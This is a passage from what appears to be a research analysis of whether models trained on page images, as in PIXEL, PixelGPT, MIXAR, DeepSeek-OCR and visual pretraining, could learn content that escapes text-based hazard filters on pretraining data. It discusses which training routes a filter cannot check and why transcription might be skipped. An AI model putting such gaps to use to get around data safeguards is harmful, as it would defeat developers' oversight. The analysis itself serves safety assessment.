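Premise 3 is that a model trained on page images learns what is written on them. A more basic question is whether a model can learn language from pictures of words at all. Researchers have studied this with pixel language models, which learn from pictures of text instead of character tokens.

These models differ from OCR programs, which only need to transcribe text correctly, not understand it. They also differ from vision-language models, which usually learn language from tokens first. If Idefics3 can explain a scanned paragraph, for example, it may have learned to do so from the typed text used to train its base model, Llama 3.1. A pixel language model has no typed text to learn from, so any skill with language must come from the pictures or from later fine-tuning.

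### How PIXEL learns

The best-known early pixel language model is PIXEL, which Rust, Lotz and colleagues (2022), in *Language Modelling with Pixels*, trained in five steps.

1. A program draws the text as a single line on a strip 16 pixels high and up to 8,464 pixels wide.
2. The software cuts the strip into 529 square patches of 16 by 16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 768 numbers, which the model converts into one vector.
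3. The software hides 25% of the patches. It hides runs of up to six neighbours, about three on average, so that whole words tend to disappear and not just pieces of letters.
4. An encoder with 86 million parameters processes the patches that remain, about 396 on a full strip.
5. A smaller decoder predicts the pixel values of the hidden patches, and training adjusts both parts to reduce the error.

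The error for a hidden patch is the mean squared difference between predicted and true values, (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)², where n is the number of values in the patch. The software first rescales the true values within each patch and excludes blank patches from the error, and no step uses characters or tokens.

Rust and colleagues compared PIXEL with BERT, a text model that learns by filling in hidden tokens. Both trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about three billion words in all. The team then replaced PIXEL's decoder with a small classifier and fine-tuned both models on labelled examples for each task.

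| Test | BERT | PIXEL |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, English | 97.2 | 96.7 |
| Sentence structure, English | 90.6 | 88.7 |
| Sentence understanding, English (GLUE, average of nine tests) | 80.0 | 74.1 |
| Finding an answer in a passage, English | 88.2 | 81.4 |
| Parts of speech, Korean | 60.0 | 94.2 |
| Parts of speech, Chinese | 58.6 | 92.8 |
| Parts of speech, Coptic | 26.5 | 96.0 |
| Finding an answer in a passage, Korean | 14.9 | 78.0 |

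In English, PIXEL nearly matched BERT on grammar but fell further behind on meaning. It did far better than BERT in scripts missing from the training data, because it can process anything a program can draw. BERT has a fixed vocabulary and replaced 93.6% of the Coptic text with a marker for unknown words. PIXEL learned the Coptic task from labelled Coptic examples, so its lead means that its way of processing shapes adapted quickly to new ones, not that it had picked up Coptic from English books.

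PIXEL's English scores probably don't come from fine-tuning alone. *Pixology* (Tatariya, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) reports results for ViT-MAE, a vision model with a design very similar to PIXEL's, fine-tuned on the same language tasks. ViT-MAE averaged 58 on GLUE, against 74 for PIXEL and 80 for BERT, so training on pictures of text taught PIXEL something about language.

Learning to transcribe seems to teach a model much less about language. *Improving Language Understanding from Screenshots* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists results for Donut, a model trained to transcribe document images. On eight of the nine GLUE tests, Donut averaged 57.2, while PIXEL averaged 76.0. A model can therefore learn to transcribe text well without learning much about what sentences mean.

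### What the training leaves in the model

Tatariya and colleagues also looked for linguistic information inside PIXEL. They kept the model fixed and trained a small classifier on the output of each of its 12 layers, a method known as probing. In the lowest layers, PIXEL performed much like ViT-MAE, which suggests that it was processing shapes. Information about syntax peaked around the ninth layer, later than in BERT. On the two tests of more complex meaning, PIXEL remained well behind BERT.

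Part of the reason may be that PIXEL uses some of its layers to identify different sets of pixels as the same word. BERT receives a common word as the same vocabulary entry every time. In PIXEL's strip, the word "cool" can begin at the left edge of one patch or in the middle of another, so the pixels in each patch differ.

In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well PIXEL could label film reviews as positive or negative with and without further training. With the pretrained model fixed and only a simple classifier on top, BERT got 86.1% right and PIXEL 66.7%. When the whole model was fine-tuned on labelled reviews, BERT reached 92.3% and PIXEL 85.9%. PIXEL's pretraining clearly helped, since a randomly initialised copy reached 54.0%, but much of the benefit appeared only after fine-tuning.

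The fine-tuning was also unreliable. On a harder task, BERT learned the task in all ten runs at each of six learning rates, while PIXEL never learned it at the highest or lowest rate. In a longer experiment, PIXEL's successful runs needed a median of 21 passes through the data to reach their best result, compared with three for BERT. These findings matter for premise 4 as well as premise 3. Chatbot users don't fine-tune the model on labelled examples before asking a question, so knowledge that surfaces only after such training would be of little use to them.

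### Narrowing the gap with text models

Later researchers brought pixel models closer to BERT, but mostly by methods that wouldn't work on an untranscribed scan. In *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models*, Lotz, Salesky and colleagues (2023) dealt with the problem of "cool" by rendering text with two characters in each patch and no patch crossing a word boundary, so that a word always produces the same patches. PIXEL's average on GLUE rose from 74.1 to 78.0, and a model a quarter of its size scored 75.4.

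Scanned pages don't come with their letters lined up in a grid, and Gao and colleagues expect such alignment to be hard to achieve with scans and web pages. Models trained on neat patches may also do poorly on untidy ones. When Lotz and colleagues trained a small model on the two-character layout and then fine-tuned it on the original one, its score fell from 75.4 to 53.0. Fonts cause similar trouble, and Rust and colleagues found that PIXEL can perform poorly when text looks different from the text in its pretraining. Training on millions of real scans would give a model more variety, so this weakness may be partly a result of the clean laboratory setting.

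Gao and colleagues' method, Patch-and-Text Prediction, adds text back into training. It replaces a quarter of the tokens with a visible mask symbol before drawing the text, then hides a tenth of the patches. One decoder reconstructs the missing patches, as in PIXEL, while a second writes out the missing words as tokens. The model averaged 80.2 on the eight GLUE tests, compared with 76.0 for PIXEL and 83.0 for BERT. When the researchers trained it only to predict missing words, it did better on the largest of four tests (82.4 against 80.9) and worse on the other three. They conclude that the model learns what text looks like by predicting patches and learns the language by predicting words.

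This result helps a developer who wants to filter, because much of the improvement came from giving the model the correct words during training, and a hazard filter can check those words. On the routes that a filter can't check, the model gets only the image patches.

In *Autoregressive Pre-Training on Pixels and Texts*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained PixelGPT to predict each image patch from the ones before it, the way chatbots learn to predict the next token. Its training data was pictures of academic papers, Wikipedia and web pages, all rendered from typed text. With 317 million parameters, it scored 74.2 on GLUE, almost the same as the much smaller PIXEL. They report that pixel-based models improved significantly when trained on tokens as well as pictures, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' findings.

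PIXEL can't generate text. The first pixel model that could was PIXAR (Tai, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which draws its answers one patch at a time. An OCR program then turns the images into characters. At first, just over half of PIXAR's output was legible. A short second stage of training raised that to 82%. In this stage, another network was trained to tell real patches from generated ones, and PIXAR was trained to produce patches that the other network would classify as real.

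The newest models mainly extend the approach to more languages. *Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models* (Kesen, Lotz and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of PIXEL trained on four languages, which beat an English-only version on non-Latin scripts. mPIXEL, a larger successor trained on up to 16 languages, nearly matched XLM-R, a multilingual text model trained on far more data per language, according to *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (Kesen, Kunz and colleagues, 2026). MIXAR, the successor to PIXAR, was trained on eight languages. *MIXAR* (Hu, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing the second training stage with reinforcement learning that rewards the model for legible and correct patches.

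| Model | Parameters | GLUE average | Text models in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIXEL | 86 million | 74.1 | BERT, 80.0 |
| PIXEL, two characters per patch | 86 million | 78.0 | BERT, 80.0 |
| Patch-and-Text Prediction | 86 million | 80.2 (eight tests) | BERT, 83.0 |
| PixelGPT | 317 million | 74.2 | GPT-2, 75.6; BERT, 80.0 |
| MIXAR, before reinforcement learning | 477 million | 74.6 | Multilingual GPT-2, 74.0; BERT, 80.0 |
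| mPIXEL | 307 million | 79.6 | XLM-R, 80.8 |

The rows come from different papers, and the last one averages each model's best three runs, so only comparisons within a row are safe. Even then, a small gap may make the pixel model look better than it is, because every model trains on GLUE's labelled examples. When Kesen, Kunz and colleagues probed mPIXEL without fine-tuning, it still lagged on complex meaning, and they call closing that gap an open challenge.

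A program drew all the pretraining text in the table from typed characters, so a text filter could have checked every word. The experiments are evidence about what a model can learn from pictures, but they don't reproduce a leak. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier model, PhD, that used the approach for historical documents, which are closer to the pump manual.

### Why predicting pixels teaches shapes before facts

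Suppose the pump manual contains the line "tighten the gland bolts to 45 Nm", and the training software hides the patch with the number. A text model assigns a probability to each possible token, perhaps half to "40" and half to "45". A pixel model has to predict one shade for each pixel. If a pixel is black (1) in a fraction q of the plausible answers and white (0) in the rest, a prediction p has an expected squared error of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. The best prediction is the average of the plausible answers, which here would be a sharp 4 followed by a grey blur of 0 and 5.

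Gao and colleagues' model often drew blurred grey patches, or several possible words on top of each other. PIXAR and MIXAR use a different error measure but have the same problem, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the model predicting each pixel independently of the others.

An example with invented numbers shows how little knowing the fact reduces training error. Suppose the hidden patch has 256 pixels, 60 of them black, and a 0 and a 5 differ in 30 pixels. A model that has learned only how much ink to expect would predict 60/256 for every pixel, giving a total squared error of about 46. A model that can draw digits and has narrowed the torque down to 40 or 45 would have an error of 7.5, because each of the 30 uncertain pixels contributes 0.25. Knowing the correct torque would remove the remaining 7.5, which is only about one sixth of the possible improvement. The rest comes from learning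 shapes and context.

This doesn't prove that a pixel model can't learn facts. Text models also improve mostly by learning grammar and common phrases, and they go on to learn facts once those easier gains run out. But the two kinds of model are penalized differently. A text model's penalty for a wrong token is no smaller when that token looks like the right one, whereas a pixel model that draws 46 instead of 45 gets only a few pixels wrong. It may be penalized more for drawing the right number in a slightly different font.

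Hiding a patch also tends to leave clues, such as the edge of a letter beside the gap, that let the model finish the word from its shape without understanding the sentence. Rust and colleagues hid runs of patches partly to prevent this, but Gao and colleagues found that the clues often remained. On a real scan, stains and uneven printing would presumably add errors that knowledge of pumps could not reduce. Zhang and colleagues' visual pretraining may avoid some of these problems because its model predicts the output of a vision encoder instead of raw pixels.

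### Tests that supply the facts

None of the evaluations described above is a closed-book test, in which the model must supply a fact without being given a passage that contains it. In GLUE, the model answers questions about sentences it is given, such as whether one follows from another. In the question-answering tests for PIXEL, the model is given the passage and only has to mark where the answer begins and ends.

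PIXAR and MIXAR can write answers, but their tests also put the information in the prompt. In bAbI, the model reads a few statements about people moving between rooms and then answers where someone is. In LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage. PIXAR scored 19.6% on bAbI and 13.8% on LAMBADA, compared with 26.8% and 17.1% for GPT-2, which has a similar number of parameters. The largest MIXAR beat GPT-2 on the English version of bAbI, with 34.6%, but not on English LAMBADA, where it scored 13.4%. Success on these tests shows that a model can use text in its prompt, but it is little evidence of whether the model remembers a page from training.

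One indirect sign that PIXEL has a weak memory is its score of 89.5, against BERT's 92.9, on a test of finding names of people, places and organisations in English text. Rust and colleagues point out that CANINE, a character-based model, improved on this kind of test when its developers added a store of common letter sequences, probably because this helped it memorise names. They suspect PIXEL would benefit from something similar. A model that has trouble memorising names may well have trouble memorising reagents or part numbers, though this is a guess from one type of test.

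A fairly simple direct experiment would be to train two models of the same size on the same documents, one from tokens and one from pictures, and test both on facts in those documents. The models would have to be larger than the present ones that learn from pictures. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered text model was about 14 times as large as the largest MIXAR, and it still got fewer than half of the proxy-knowledge questions right. At the size of MIXAR, both models might do too badly for the comparison to be useful.

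Unlike PIXEL, a commercial multimodal model already has a large vocabulary and a good deal of background knowledge from typed text, so it doesn't need to learn from pixels what a word is. It could probably learn more from a page image than a pixel language model can.

### How much text fits into a visual token

A model can't learn a detail that is missing from its visual tokens, so the amount of text each token can hold limits what could leak. In pixel language models, each patch becomes one visual token and holds little text. Gao and colleagues drew English text in 10-pixel type and found that a 16-by-16 patch held 0.57 of a text token on average. Hu and colleagues give two conflicting counts for MIXAR's larger patches, one of 0.42 to 0.62 text tokens for languages in the Latin alphabet and one of 0.81 to 1.20. By any of these counts, the pictures in these experiments took up about as many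 tokens as the text, or more.

Developers of newer systems try to use pictures to represent text in fewer tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek built an OCR model on this idea. According to *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025), the model can recover more than ten text tokens for every visual token it receives. If a chatbot could work from such compressed pages, its prompt could hold far more text.

The table below gives token counts for a dense pump manual page containing 1,000 text tokens, or roughly 750 words. The rows for olmOCR and for Zhang and colleagues use the figures given earlier.

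| How the page enters the model | Text tokens per visual token | Visual tokens for the page |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of 16 by 16 pixels (Gao and colleagues) | 0.57 | about 1,750 |
| Page image at olmOCR's resolution | 1 | about 1,000 |
| Visual pretraining (Zhang and colleagues) | 4 | 250 |
| *DeepSeek-OCR*, at ten to one | 10 | 100 |

The token saving depends on how full the page is. A typical PDF page has only about 300 text tokens, and at olmOCR's resolution its picture would take more than three times as many. At ten text tokens per visual token, each visual token on the dense page has to represent about 40 characters, or half a line of print.

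Such a token probably doesn't hold all 40 characters. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, suspected that DeepSeek's model was guessing some of the words from context. When they altered words and sentences so that the texts no longer made sense and context couldn't help, the model's performance dropped from about 90% to 20%. In the same test on 13 other models, traditional OCR systems, which work in separate stages, held up much better than models that go straight from picture to text. DeepSeek's model also failed completely at around 10,000 text tokens.

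For the leakage argument, which text survives compression matters more than how much survives on average. A sentence about why a pump needs a new seal is easy to complete from a blurred picture, and many typed web pages explain the same sort of thing. But a bolt torque or a part number can't be guessed from the words around it. If compression loses these first, a page image could pass on the general subject of a hazardous document without the quantities that make it dangerous. Liang and colleagues didn't test numbers separately from other words, at least in their headline results, so this remains a conjecture.

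Reading a page in the prompt is also easier than learning from it. Gao and colleagues tested reading from the prompt with language models that had to predict 256 tokens of typed text. Each model received the preceding 256 tokens as text, as a picture, or not at all. The table gives the perplexity (lower is better).

| Model | No preceding text | Preceding text as a picture | Preceding text as tokens |
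|---|---|---|---|
| 380 million parameters, trained from scratch | 10.28 | 9.66 | 8.60 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, adapted from a text model | 10.20 | 9.09 | 7.68 |

Both models could use the words in the picture, but the smaller one gained only about 37% as much from them as it could have from tokens, and the larger one about 44%. The larger model may have done better because it had already learned English from tokens, but it also had more parameters and different training data.

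In this experiment the model had access to the picture when it needed it. A leak would require the model to remember the page from training, and DeepSeek's researchers haven't shown this either. They write that OCR alone can't fully validate their idea, and they plan to try pretraining on mixed pictures and text. Compression ratios therefore give an upper limit on what a model could learn from a page, and that limit depends on how many visual tokens the developer uses for each page. Using 1,000 probably preserves every torque in the table, while using 100 saves computing power but may lose some of them.

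## Training on document pages without transcription

The visual pretraining method of Zhang and colleagues is the main example of route (d), which requires no transcript. The team, based mainly at Shanghai AI Laboratory, published its experiment in July 2026. Unlike pixel language models, its models had already learned language from text. The team reports that these models then improved more when trained on pictures of scientific papers than on the papers' extracted text. If part of that improvement came from learning the papers' content, premise 3 holds on the route that is hardest to check with a text filter.

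### Turning a page into a sequence

The software prepares each page in five steps.

1. It draws the PDF page as a colour image and resizes it to a square.
2. A vision encoder with 27 layers processes the image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels and merges each block of four patches into one visual token, which therefore covers 32 by 32 pixels. The encoder is frozen, meaning that training never changes its parameters.
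3. The software throws away the blank parts of the page. It treats a patch as blank if its pixels hardly vary and it is very bright or very dark, and it keeps a visual token if any of the token's four patches has content.
4. It puts the remaining tokens in order from left to right and top to bottom, and converts each vector to the size that the language model uses.
5. The language model processes the tokens in that order and, at each position, predicts the vector of the next one.

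By a rough calculation, a person could make out some of the words on these pages, but subscripts and small print would be a blur. A dense page with 1,000 text tokens comes to about 250 visual tokens. If print and figures cover 70% of the page, the full square image is about 19 tokens wide, or roughly 600 pixels. An 11-inch page drawn at that size has about 55 pixels per inch, which makes capital letters in ten-point type around five pixels tall. The pages may have been sharper if they held more text than this example assumes.

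At that size, one visual token covers fragments of about three lines of print. The next token covers the next fragments of the same lines, and in a two-column paper the sequence runs straight across the gap between the columns. Predicting the next visual token is therefore only loosely similar to predicting the next word, because the model has to continue several sentences at once.

The savings would also be smaller for the pump manual. The team counts a patch as bright only above 95% of full brightness, so the margins of a yellowed scan would probably count as content and stay in the sequence.

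### Picking the right token out of a batch

The model doesn't have to draw the next part of the page. It has to pick out the correct visual token from all those in the same batch, the group of examples that the software processes together. In the main setting a batch has 8,192 visual tokens, which is about 33 pages of 250 tokens each. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, comes from three formulas:

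s(i,j) = cos(û(i+1), u(j+1)) / τ

p(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i,k))

L = −(1/|B|) Σᵢ log p(i,i)

Here i is a position in the batch, û(i+1) is the vector that the model predicts for the token after it, and u(j+1) is the frozen encoder's actual output for the token after position j. Cosine similarity, written cos, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The temperature τ is 0.07, and dividing by it magnifies small differences in similarity. The score s(i,j) measures how well prediction i fits candidate j. The second formula turns the scores for one prediction into probabilities that add up to 1, with k running over all the candidates. B is the set of positions in the batch and |B| is the number of positions. L is the average of −log p(i,i), where p(i,i) is the probability that the model gives to the correct candidate.

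Suppose the model has reached "tighten the gland bolts to" in the pump manual, and the batch contains only three candidates. The model's prediction has a similarity of 0.80 to the true next token, which shows "45 Nm"; 0.73 to a token from another page, which shows "40 Nm"; and 0.10 to a token that shows part of a drawing. Dividing these similarities by 0.07 gives scores of 11.43, 10.43 and 1.43. These give the correct token a probability of 0.73, so the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the "40 Nm" token weren't in the batch, the probability would be over 0.9999 and the loss almost zero. A model choosing at random among 8,192 candidates would have a loss of about 9.0.

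In this example, training rewards the model for learning the torque only if the batch also contains something that looks like the right answer but has a different number. This will often be true in a table of torques, where neighbouring cells look similar, but seldom for a number in the middle of a sentence. In most cases the model can find the right token by predicting what kind of print comes next.

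The vision encoder may make the task even easier. Encoders of this type normally let every patch influence every other, so the vector for one token can contain traces of its neighbours, including the next one. The language model processes the tokens in order, but only after the encoder has processed the whole page. Some of its apparent predictions could come from recovering those traces, which takes no knowledge of pumps.

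Each training step combined a batch of ordinary text, with the usual next-token loss, and a batch of visual tokens, whose loss had a weight of 0.1. Both losses adjust the same language model, so something learned from a page could affect an answer to a typed question.

### The same PDFs in two forms

Zhang and colleagues compared page images with text by giving both to copies of the same model. They started with four finished models. Qwen 3.5, from Alibaba, and Llama 3.2 Vision, from Meta, could already process images. Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 were text-only. Each model had three versions:

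- The base version had no further pretraining.
- The text version trained on about 100 billion tokens of other text and on the scientific PDFs as parsed text, which added about 80 billion tokens.
- The page-image version trained on the same 100 billion tokens of other text and on the same PDFs as images, which added about 20 billion visual tokens.

The token counts are for the Qwen models. All three versions then went through the same fine-tuning to make them reason step by step and answer in the expected format. The parser MinerU2.5 produced the text. The team says only that the other text didn't come from PDFs, and doesn't report checking whether it covered the same papers. Many scientific papers are also on the web as typed abstracts or full web pages, so the page-image models could have been trained on some of the same content as text.

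Training the main Qwen 3.5 model, which has 35 billion parameters, took about 36 hours on 128 accelerators (chips for training AI models), plus about ten hours of fine-tuning. That is little computation by the standards of large developers, so many organisations could repeat the experiment or use the method.

### Scores on typed questions

The team tested the models on typed questions from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option multiple-choice questions in graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics competition for school students, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a collection of very hard questions from specialists. Scores are percentages.

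| Model | Version | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | AIME | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | Base | 82.31 | 77.84 | 81.56 | 14.39 |
| | Text | 83.91 | 76.24 | 89.58 | 15.70 |
| | Page images | 85.09 | 79.29 | 90.21 | 16.67 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | Base | 47.24 | 27.46 | 8.02 | 6.41 |
| | Text | 50.60 | 30.24 | 13.75 | 6.08 |
| | Page images | 51.52 | 33.08 | 18.54 | 7.00 |
| Qwen 3 | Base | 81.21 | 75.06 | 75.44 | 10.59 |
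| | Text | 81.52 | 74.94 | 74.99 | 11.39 |
| | Page images | 81.94 | 77.08 | 76.98 | 11.77 |
| Llama 3.1 | Base | 59.48 | 39.71 | 24.17 | 6.75 |
| | Text | 60.64 | 43.88 | 23.65 | 6.79 |
| | Page images | 62.77 | 47.10 | 24.27 | 7.17 |

The page-image version scored higher than the text version in all 16 comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.8 points. It also scored higher than the base version every time, while the text version scored lower than the base five times.

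The consistency is the best evidence that the effect is real, because the individual differences are small. On GPQA, a three-point difference is about six questions. The team gives no error margins, and the 16 comparisons come from only four pairs of trained models. If page images and text were equally good, there would still be a one in 16 chance that all four pairs favoured page images.

Scores differ between the paper's main comparison and a smaller one in its appendix. The appendix doesn't name the model, but it is probably Qwen 3, since two of the scores match the Qwen 3 scores exactly. In the smaller comparison, the base model scores 69.57 on GPQA instead of 75.06, and the page-image version scores 75.95 instead of 77.08. The advantage of page images over text shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.0. The team also chose its budget of 8,192 visual tokens after comparing the results of several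 budgets, and describes no similar search for the text version.

### Other explanations for the gain

The gains on GPQA and MMLU-Pro may show that the models absorbed knowledge from the figures, equations and other visual content of the papers, as the researchers infer. But the experiment doesn't rule out several other explanations, partly because it didn't include a model trained on the 100 billion tokens of other text without any PDFs.

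The published Qwen 3.5 scores on GPQA don't establish how much the page images helped, because they don't include a version trained on the other text alone. The base scored 77.84, the text version 76.24 and the page-image version 79.29. If the other text alone would have raised the score to 79, the page images added almost nothing and the parsed PDFs did harm, perhaps because of parsing errors. If the other text alone would have lowered it to 76, the images added about three points.

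The team reports that the gains grew with the number of visual tokens. By their figures, the gain from page images reached 1.27 times the gain from text on MMLU-Pro, 2.02 times on GPQA and 2.88 times on AIME. The first two figures match the Llama 3.2 Vision scores in the table, but the same scores give only 1.84 for AIME. The growth is some evidence that the pages themselves contributed. That evidence is weakened because the researchers also describe the rise as happening over the course of training, when the amount of other text would have been growing too.

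The pattern across benchmarks isn't clear evidence that the models learned new facts, either. The largest advantage of page images over text was 4.8 points, for Llama 3.2 Vision on AIME, a set of competition problems for school students that depend far more on method than on facts from research papers. The team attributes the small gains on HLE to the benchmark mostly testing hard multi-step reasoning, but AIME does that too.

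Text-only models benefited about as much as models that could already process images, although a model that can read the words on a page should find it easier to learn from them. On GPQA, training on page images beat training on text by 3.1 and 2.8 points for the two models with vision and by 2.1 and 3.2 points for the two without. Visual pretraining does not directly teach a text-only model that a certain pattern of ink means "bolt". The vision encoder may supply part of that connection if its developers trained it with text, and so may the fine-tuning. But the similar gains suggest that the improvement could come from something other than reading.

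The resolution results add to the doubt. When the researchers lowered the maximum resolution and kept the number of visual tokens per batch the same, the models still did well and beat the text version. Lower resolution fits more pages into each batch, which could make up for some loss of detail. But if the gains depended on reading particular words and numbers, making the print harder to read should reduce them at least somewhat.

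Some of the gain could also come from mere familiarity with scientific language, an effect O'Brien and colleagues suspected in their experiment with false biology documents.

The team doesn't report checking whether the PDFs overlap with the test questions, and research papers sometimes print examples from benchmarks. If the page-image models had learned answers from such pages, that would weaken the claim about reasoning, but it would be good evidence for premise 3, because the models would have learned specific content from images and used it later.

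All the starting models already had a good deal of scientific knowledge from ordinary text. None had gone through a hazard filter, as far as the team reports, so the experiment can't show a model gaining knowledge that was available to it only in pictures. Llama 3.2 Vision came closest to starting without the relevant knowledge on GPQA, where its base model scored 27.46 and guessing would score 25. Training on page images raised the score to 33.08, or about 11 more correct answers out of 198. Training on the text version gained about half as many.

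### Pages that are mostly words

A page of plain prose tests the leakage argument better than a page full of diagrams, because a text filter removes words. Zhang and colleagues sorted their test examples by how much each one depends on figures, tables, equations and layout. The page-image and text versions did equally well on examples made up mostly of text, and the advantage of page images grew with the amount of visual structure.

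An earlier paper from the same group, *Exploring Visual Pretraining for Learning Language Intelligence* (2026), makes a more direct comparison. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues describe a method called MAPLE, in which a language model predicts hidden parts of a page image from the visible parts. They report that on mathematics it beat text pretraining by up to 40.2% in relative terms, averaged over four benchmarks.

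*Exploring Visual Pretraining for Learning Language Intelligence*, a second-hand summary on the research-paper website Paper Notes, describes a control experiment. The researchers rendered documents from their LaTeX source as pages, then trained one model on the pages and another on the text. The two models had identical curves. Since nothing is lost in text taken from the source, the researchers concluded that the usual advantage of page images comes from information that text extraction discards.

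The control experiment is the closest published work to the case that should worry a developer with a hazard filter, where the page contains only what the text would have said. If the model learned as much from the pictures as from the text, premise 3 would be true in a strong form. But the results would also be equal if the model learned little from either, and the summary doesn't include a model trained on neither.

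The text baseline in these experiments also looks weak. According to Paper Notes, the small model InternLM2-1.8B scored 31.24 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before any further training. Text pretraining lowered that to 18.20, while MAPLE raised it to 36.23. Reading more mathematics is unlikely to have made the model forget school arithmetic. The drop more likely comes from changes in how it writes out its answers, which would make MAPLE look better by comparison. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on another set of problems, MAPLE raised the score by only about a point, from 30.32 to 31.48, while text pretraining lowered it to 22.94.

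According to the summary, the page reconstructions were blurry and unreadable when the researchers bypassed the language model, and much sharper when they used it. This shows that a model can use what it has learned from text to work out what is printed on a page. Leakage requires the reverse, where the model uses what it has learned from a page when working with text.

In MAPLE, the model also had to reconstruct the page's pixels. Zhang and colleagues tried this with their newer method, adding a decoder of about 300 million parameters. They left it out because training took about 1.4 times as long and the results improved little or not at all. If reproducing the exact letters had helped the models learn what the letters said, their scores might have improved, although tests of reasoning could easily miss such an effect.

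### How close page and text vectors become

Zhang and colleagues also measured whether the model represents a page's image and its transcript similarly. They took 100 pages from scientific PDFs held out of training and gave Qwen 3.5 each page once as an image and once as text. They averaged the vectors from the model's last layer to get one vector for each image and one for each transcript, and compared these vectors before and after visual pretraining.

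| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the average image vector and the average text vector | 1.665 | 0.661 |
| Cosine similarity between a page's image and its transcript | 0.631 | 0.907 |
| Similarity of the two sets' overall geometry (linear CKA, maximum 1) | 0.657 | 0.745 |
| Pages with the same nearest neighbour among images and among transcripts | 14% | 31% |
| Overlap between the ten nearest neighbours | 39.5% | 49.6% |

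The first two measures could improve trivially if the model started to produce similar vectors for everything. The team points out that the nearest-neighbour measure improved most when they counted only the single closest page, which they would not expect from such a collapse.

A second test makes a collapse even less likely. The researchers gave the model a page image and measured how much the image reduced the loss on each of 100 transcripts, which shows how well the model can use the image to predict the text. The correct transcript ranked first for 99% of the images after visual pretraining, up from 64% for the comparison model, which they describe in one place as the original model and in another as the text-pretrained one. Before visual pretraining, a few transcripts ranked high for almost any image, but this largely stopped afterwards.

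These results are good evidence that the model connects page images with text more closely than before, without training on matched pairs. They are weaker evidence that it learned facts from the pages. An average over a whole page reflects its subject and style, and would hardly change if a bolt torque went from 45 to 40. Picking the right transcript out of 100 is also fairly easy when the pages come from different papers, because a few legible words are enough to tell a paper on enzymes from one on bridges. Both tests also give the model the page, so it doesn't need to remember anything.

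The largest benefits of visual pretraining also appear on tasks that include a picture. On ChartQAPro, which tests questions about charts, Qwen 3.5 scored 61.80 when trained on page images and 56.42 when trained on text. Llama 3.2 Vision scored 27.67 with page images and 22.23 with text. On MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about pictures, Llama 3.2 Vision scored 44.40 with page images and 39.60 with text. The simplest explanation is that training on pages mainly makes a model better at processing pages.

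The team describes visual pretraining as an addition to text pretraining and warns against treating it as independent of language pretraining. It observes that the training strongly encourages the model to capture visual presentation and structure, and it leaves open whether the method would work on images other than dense scientific PDFs. A poorly scanned pump manual is arguably an untested case.

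The experiments therefore support premise 3 only weakly. They show that training on untranscribed pages can help a model answer typed questions, but not that the model can learn a particular fact from such a page. The same researchers produced the results in both papers, and no other group seems to have published a replication or a detailed critique yet.

### Intern-S2-Preview

Shanghai AI Laboratory has already used visual pretraining in a model with 397 billion parameters. *Intern-S2-Preview* describes it as a lightweight stage of pretraining, with the same frozen encoder, removal of blank areas and loss as in the experiment. The laboratory has published the model's parameters, so anyone can download and retrain it. It appears to be the only model released so far that was trained this way, and some of the researchers from the experiment also worked on it.

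*Intern-S2-Preview* doesn't report how many pages the model trained on or compare it with a version that skipped this stage. It does report results on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of 1,000 short factual questions answered without search tools. Intern-S2-Preview scored 69.90, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, a model of the same size, scored 54.80. Qwen3.5-397B may be the starting point for Intern-S2-Preview, since the smaller version with 35 billion parameters continued from a Qwen 3.5 model.

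There is no good reason to think that visual pretraining caused the 15-point difference on SimpleQA-Verified. The model also trained on large collections of scientific text and on interleaved data, followed by fine-tuning, several kinds of reinforcement learning and a final stage that merged two specialised models. Any of these could have affected how many facts it recalls or how willing it is to answer. The test also covers a broad range of topics, so most of its answers are unlikely to be in scientific papers.

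*Intern-S2-Preview* mentions no hazard filter for the pages used in visual pretraining, as with the interleaved data. The safety measures it does describe come later in training. The fine-tuning data includes examples for what the team calls safety alignment, and the researchers removed unsafe tasks and those with toxic content from the practice tasks they built for the model to carry out with software tools. Those steps affect the model's behavior rather than what it learned from the pages. The developers may have screened the PDFs without reporting it.

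On the download page for *Intern-S2-Preview-397B*, InternLM presents training without parsing as an advantage because it preserves the links between text and pictures. InternLM probably had parsed text for many of the pages anyway, since it writes that visual pretraining learns from the same documents as its ordinary text pretraining. A developer with both versions could run a hazard filter on the text and remove the matching page images with almost no extra work.

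A developer without parsed text would have to pay to transcribe the pages. If the PDFs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment average 1,000 text tokens a page, the 80 billion tokens come from about 80 million pages, which would cost about $15,000 to transcribe at olmOCR's price. The 36-hour training run would cost around $12,000 at the H100 rental price that Poznanski and colleagues assumed, so transcription could double the cost of a run like this one. That is a small sum for any organisation able to train such models, but it is large enough relative to the run that a team might skip transcription if nobody asks for it.

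How developers store training data could make it harder to check later. The software in the experiment can load visual tokens that the vision encoder computed in advance, so a training set might contain only vectors and no readable pages. Without a record of the source files, an auditor could not check the words, so it is safer to screen the PDFs before the encoder runs.

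## Whether knowledge from page images answers typed questions, and how much would matter

Premise 4 is that a model can use what it learned from page images to answer a typed question. Three abilities can look like evidence for it:

- Reading means making out the words in an image that a user supplies.
- Linking means recognising what a supplied image shows and recalling facts about it that the model learned from text.
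- Transfer means stating in text a fact that the model met only in images during training, with no image in the prompt.

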